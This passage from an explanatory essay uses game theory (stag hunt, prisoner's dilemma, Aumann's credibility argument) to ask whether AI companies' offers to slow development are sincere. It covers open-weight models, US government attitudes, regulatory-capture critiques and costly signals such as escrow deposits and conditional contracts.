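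Any company that stays outside an agreement can gain from the restraint of those inside it. Hindustan Times reported that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the accord. Signing has not made companies slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Open-weight models are a harder problem, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They also limit how long companies can hold back their own products. If a company stops releasing new models and a free one is only a few months behind, the company's customers will soon have little reason to keep paying. Chinese companies published new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and an American law would not bind them.

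The American companies disagree about openness. Days before the July petition, several of them supported it in another open letter. Anthropic did not sign that letter. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

Publishing research might slow the race. In Gan's model, companies that immediately shared every finding about making AI more capable would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, they would be tempted to keep their best ideas private, and whatever they did publish would also reach China.

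### A government that wants to win

The July petition and Amodei's second step both depend on the US government, which mostly sees AI as a contest with China. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China would gain from a slowdown. A viral post on the Chinese platform WeChat, supposedly by an engineer at DeepSeek, applies the same reasoning to an American company, comparing Anthropic getting superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

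Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, gives another reason for reluctance to slow down, which is that investment in AI may reach 2.5 per cent of American output next year, so a slowdown would hurt much more of the economy than a few companies. Martin also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible. People who believe this will regard an indefinite pause as impractical and ask only for enough time to prepare.

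### Whether the companies could simply stop

David Sacks says companies that want to slow down can do so without permission. He sees their appeals to government as requests for protection from competition, and argues that if Amodei believes AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, asks whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should set the rules for the world. Mark Zuckerberg has told companies to police themselves without forming a cartel.

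Sacks is right that each company is free to stop. But in Gan's model, a company that slowed down alone would give up a great deal and gain much less safety than under a common rule. Someone can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to go first, just as someone can support higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company came to believe otherwise. Unlike most offers made in 2026, this promise does not depend on what rivals do. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether AI can be built safely, and its revenue would depend on the answer.

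It is plausible in general that large companies seek regulation to protect themselves from smaller competitors, since they can more easily afford lawyers and inspectors. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that bans on Sunday alcohol sales were supported both by Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and by bootleggers, who profited from the ban. An AI company could support restrictions on AI both because it believes they are right and because it would profit from them.

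Some details of Amodei's proposal don't fit the charge well, though. He writes that obeying the new law should not shield a company from liability, a protection that established companies usually want. The waiting period could also hurt the leader most. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, followers would not have to wait. A 60-day delay would then erase up to two thirds of a three-month lead. The same rule would help a company that had fallen behind, and some of Anthropic's critics suspect that it would benefit in this way. Gomez's objection stands regardless of motive, and is a reason for elected governments to write the rules.

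### What an offer reveals

A sincere player in a stag hunt would offer to slow down if others do, but so would a player in a prisoner's dilemma, because it also wants its rival to hold back.

A racer (a player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs) has even more reason to offer to slow down than a cautious player (one with stag-hunt payoffs). In the original weapon example, if the rival believes the racer's offer and restrains itself, the racer builds alone and gets 2. If the rival doesn't believe the offer, both build and the racer gets −3. Being believed is therefore worth 5 to the racer. It is worth only 3 to the cautious player, who gets 0 if believed and −3 if not.

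The game theorist Robert Aumann made a related point in 1990. Even in a stag hunt, a player that plans to build may want its rival to hold back, so its promise to hold back is weak evidence of what it will do. With the stag-hunt payoffs above, a player that builds gets −1 if its rival holds back and −3 if its rival also builds.

Suppose a cautious company thinks its rival is equally likely to be cautious or a racer. With these payoffs, it should hold back only if the chance that the rival builds is below one third. If both kinds of rival would make the same offer, the offer leaves that chance at one half, and the company should keep building. Seeing the rival do something that every cautious company would do lowers the chance below one third only if fewer than half of racers would do it too.

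An act can show that a company is cautious only if it demands a larger sacrifice from a racer than from a cautious company. Merely spending money doesn't meet this condition. A cautious company would give up as much as 3 to be believed, but a racer would give up as much as 5, so the racer could match any sacrifice that is the same for both.

Accepting a delay might show that a company's offer to slow down is sincere, because a racer cares more about being first than a cautious company does. Suppose each week of delay does 1 unit of harm to a racer and 0.4 to a cautious company, while being believed benefits them by 5 and 3 units (these numbers are invented). The racer would accept at most 5 weeks of delay in return for being believed, and the cautious company at most 7.5. A six-week delay would then be convincing, but a four-week delay would prove nothing because both companies would accept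 it.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks and OpenAI's pause in September are the closest that companies have come to such an act. They are better evidence than a petition, but nobody outside the companies knows how much a week's delay costs them. Both companies also had other reasons to wait, such as protecting their models from theft. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing. That delay could be expensive, but AI shares fell soon afterwards, so OpenAI may also have had a financial reason to wait.

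Coxon's financial sacrifice is easier to interpret. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he left before his stock options vested. This is good evidence that he believes his own warning, but we can infer little from it about what his former employers would do if their rivals stopped.

### Acts that would be more convincing

A company could make its offer to slow down credible by making it unprofitable for itself to cheat. Suppose it deposited 3 with an independent body and would lose the money if it built while its rival held back. A racer's payoff for building alone would then fall from 2 to −1, the same as in the stag hunt, so the rival would no longer need to know whether the company was a racer. Embedded evaluators could help enforce such a pledge if they were allowed to publish how much computing power a company devotes to making its models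 more capable.

A company could also sign a contract that takes effect only when every named rival has signed it. If the contract were enforceable, cautious players and racers would both sign, since both prefer mutual restraint (0) to a mutual race (−3). Only a player in deadlock, who prefers the race, would refuse. A refusal would therefore be evidence of deadlock, although a company that preferred restraint might also refuse because it doubted that anyone could enforce the contract. None of the proposals since 2023 has taken this form. Governments could similarly offer to open their data centres to inspection if the other side did the same.

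The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and invited the United States to join it. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, partly because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, and the moratorium ended in 1987. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Western governments took this much more seriously, because a surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed those tanks. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be to give up, under outside supervision, some of the chips it uses to develop its next model while keeping those that serve its customers.
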